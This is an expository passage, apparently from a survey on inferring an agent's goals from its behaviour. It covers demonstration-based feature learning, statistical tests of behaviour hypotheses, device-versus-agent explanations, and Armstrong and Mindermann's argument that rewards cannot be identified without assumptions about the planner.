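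The robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, since people tend to keep a feature steady when they attend to it. To judge how much variation is a lot, it compares the demonstrations with those of simulated demonstrators who either did or did not attend to each feature. A language model removes features irrelevant to the task, such as the distance to a fork. The robot then names the feature it is unsure about and asks for demonstrations that take it into account. In simulations, this method recovered the true preferences better than asking about features at random.

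Twelve people tried three versions of the request on a real robot arm. When the robot named the unclear feature, the new demonstrations improved its performance by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the difference between the worst and best test paths. Performance fell by 0.018 when the robot asked for more demonstrations without explanation, and by 0.016 when it first showed people what it had learned. These effects are small, and the researchers supplied the correct feature each time, so the study tested the value of the explanation and not the robot's ability to find the gap. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) proposes using the detected gaps to correct the robot's posterior, then using that posterior as the prior for a round of targeted questions about the person's preferences. Both methods look for neglected features only among those the robot already has, so neither would add washing up to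 the helper's list.

### Testing a hypothesised behaviour

Statisticians have long tested whether a model could have produced a set of data, but they usually assume that the observations are independent and come from one distribution. The moves of an agent that responds to others rarely meet these conditions. *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2019) presents a test that doesn't need them and only requires the model to give a probability for each action after any history.

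At each step, the program draws a simulated action from the hypothesis and adds it to a simulated record. It scores how well the real and simulated records fit the hypothesis and calculates the difference between the scores. To find out how large a difference can arise by chance, it generates and scores more simulated records, usually fifty. It fits a skewed bell curve to the resulting differences and rejects the hypothesis if the real difference falls where the curve is below 1 per cent of its peak.

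The result depends on which scores are used. One score averages the probability of each action taken, divided by the probability of the most likely action at that step. Another measures how close the probability of each action was to that of a typical draw. A third compares how often each action occurred overall with how often the hypothesis predicted it. In the kitchen example, the soup hypothesis gives both places a probability of 0.5 on every trip, so every possible record gets the same value on each of the first two scores, and neither can detect the alternation. A score that counted changes of place would detect it easily, but someone has to think to include it.

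The researchers first simulated 1,000 interactions of 10,000 steps each, in which agents chose between 2, 10 or 20 actions with probabilities that changed randomly at each step. The hypothesis was correct in half of the interactions. With most combinations of scores, the program made the right decision at nearly every step. The score based on overall frequencies did very badly when used alone, because over a long period these agents all use each action about equally often.

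The test was less accurate in the 78 two-player games from the study of priors, where agents adapted to each other's moves. It usually accepted correct hypotheses but often failed to reject wrong ones. The program has only the observed moves to work from, so it has no data on how the other agent would have responded to moves that nobody made. Accuracy improved significantly when the observing player chose its own moves at random, which revealed more of the other agent's behaviour. Accuracy remained fairly low for agents controlled by neural networks, partly because two different networks could have almost identical action probabilities.

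Albrecht and colleagues point out that an observer can also test its whole distribution by averaging the predictions of all the types, weighted by their current probabilities, and treating the result as one hypothesis. This matters because the observer acts on the average rather than on any single type. If the test keeps rejecting the hypothesis, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy suggest building a new one or switching to a default plan, such as the plan whose worst possible outcome is least bad. They recommend combining the test with other evidence, which is sensible because an observer that tests at every step will sometimes reject a correct hypothesis by chance.

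### Whether the agent has goals at all

A more basic mistake is to look for goals in something that has none. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes explaining a system by its physical workings from explaining it by its beliefs and desires. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground would not explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room at 20 degrees" are equally simple descriptions. For a program that plays Go, "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its internal settings.

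Orseau and colleagues, whose rule for switching goals appeared earlier, turn this distinction into a calculation. A device chooses each action from a lookup table, using only what is in front of it and its last action. An agent heads for one of four coloured balloons but sometimes makes errors. The observer gives each kind of explanation a prior probability of one half, averages over the devices and over the agents, and applies Bayes' rule. The table shows how surprising the path is under each explanation, on the same logarithmic scale as before, so a lower number means a better explanation.

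| Path of the simulated triangle | Surprise as a device | Surprise as an agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

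The long route still counts as goal-directed because the balloon was hard to reach, and few simple tables would have led there. The posterior for the random path has the same weakness as the kitchen posterior. The observer gives "device" a probability of 0.92, even though a model that picked one of the four directions at random would have had a surprise of 138.6, lower than either.

This test would detect a problem in the washing-up case. A device that reacts to its last position can learn the rule "go to the other place", and under that model the twenty trips have a probability of 1 in 220. Averaged over tea, soup and salad, their probability is about 1 in 3 million. The helper would therefore conclude, with a probability above 0.9999, that the colleague is a device. This is wrong because the colleague does have a goal, but the result would at least show the helper that none of the three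 goals it considered explains the trips.

### What no check on behaviour can settle

All these checks depend on finding behaviour that the model fails to predict. But a model can predict everything the colleague will ever do and still be wrong about what the colleague wants. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person as a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward function into behaviour, including all the person's biases and mistakes. They then suppose that the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, and ask what this reveals about the reward function.

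An agent's reward function cannot be inferred from its behaviour without assumptions about its planner. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because the planner could ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behaviour. The table shows three pairs of planner and reward function that fit any agent's behaviour perfectly.

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and produces the observed behaviour | Zero everywhere |
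| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |

Reversing a sensible explanation produces a more troubling pair. Suppose the colleague wants tea, so the kettle is worth 2 and the fridge 0, and with beta = 1 they go to the kettle with probability 0.881. Someone who hates tea, with values of −2 and 0, would go to the kettle with the same probability if they favoured bad actions as strongly as the first colleague favours good ones. If the helper gave the two explanations equal probability, boiling water would be worth 10 under one and −10 under the other, for an average of 0. Every other action would also average 0, so the helper would have no reason to prefer any action.

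Observing the person in several environments resolves some of the ambiguities described earlier, but it doesn't help here because the observer already knows what the person would do in all of them. A result by Tom Everitt and colleagues implies that, whatever the helper then does, its loss is at least half the largest possible loss under some reward function that fits the behaviour.

Preferring the simpler explanation, as scientists often do when theories fit equally well, can't separate the tea lover from the perverse tea hater if simplicity means program length. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and a reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that describes them. Any pair that fits the colleague contains a description of the colleague's behaviour, because running the planner on the reward function produces that behaviour. The three pairs in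 the table need only that description and a few extra lines of code, so they are close to the shortest possible. Reversing a sensible pair adds little more than two minus signs to the program.

The sensible pair is probably longer than the three in the table, because it has to specify how far each bias distorts each choice. In one experiment, people's bids for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. If the sensible pair needs 100 more bits than a degenerate one, a prior that halves the probability for each extra bit makes it 2¹⁰⁰ times less likely. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible pair is longer. They base this on the variety of human biases and the failure of past attempts to find a simple account of rationality. The result about reversed pairs doesn't depend on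 this conjecture.

### How much the argument assumes

The length of a program depends on the programming language, so someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is a single character and every alternative is very long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign or finding the largest of several numbers, take only short programs. They rely on intuition to decide how short is short enough. This is a gap in the formal argument, but it doesn't make simplicity a reliable guide, because a designer who picks a language that favours sensible explanations has already decided what is sensible. Evidence usually outweighs the choice of language eventually, but it can't here because all the competing pairs make the same predictions.

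Other measures of simplicity don't clearly solve the problem either. If the measure counts running time as well as length, the planner that ignores rewards still ranks near the top, because it runs as fast as the behaviour itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes the three pairs in the table, but still allows the reversed pair and mixtures of the three that spread the complexity more evenly.

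The argument depends much more on having no assumptions about the planner. The kitchen helper, however, assumes the softmax rule with a positive beta, which rules out the perverse tea hater from the start. The helper may still be right about the tea, but the theorem shows that its conclusion rests partly on an assumption that no amount of watching could confirm. Almost everyone would accept that people choose what they want more often than what they hate. Milder cases, such as the regretful smoker from earlier, are harder because the observer needs some view of whether desire or temptation is the more plausible explanation.

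Asking the person helps a great deal in practice, but what people say is also behaviour. Someone who hates tea, but whose planner reverses everything, would ask for tea. To learn from the answer, the helper must assume that people usually say what they mean. Merker and colleagues' robot makes a similar assumption, that people attend to a feature once the robot has named it.

People judge one another's wishes and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a small number of them would let an observer infer the rest from data. This research programme is reasonable, but it may not lead to a single answer. Studies have found that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people sometimes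 change their minds about which of their own choices were rational.

An observer could also examine how the agent reaches its decisions. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a strong hand, which loses only if he holds one particular pair of cards. She stays in, either because she wants his money and has calculated that he probably has a weaker hand, or because she wants to flatter him by losing and has judged from his confident manner that he probably has a stronger one. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but here they lead to the same action. If Alice were a program, the observer could read its code to see whether it estimated the chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it stayed in when that chance was high or low. But the observer would have to be sure that a variable labelled "chance of winning" really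 meant that, and human brains don't have such labels.
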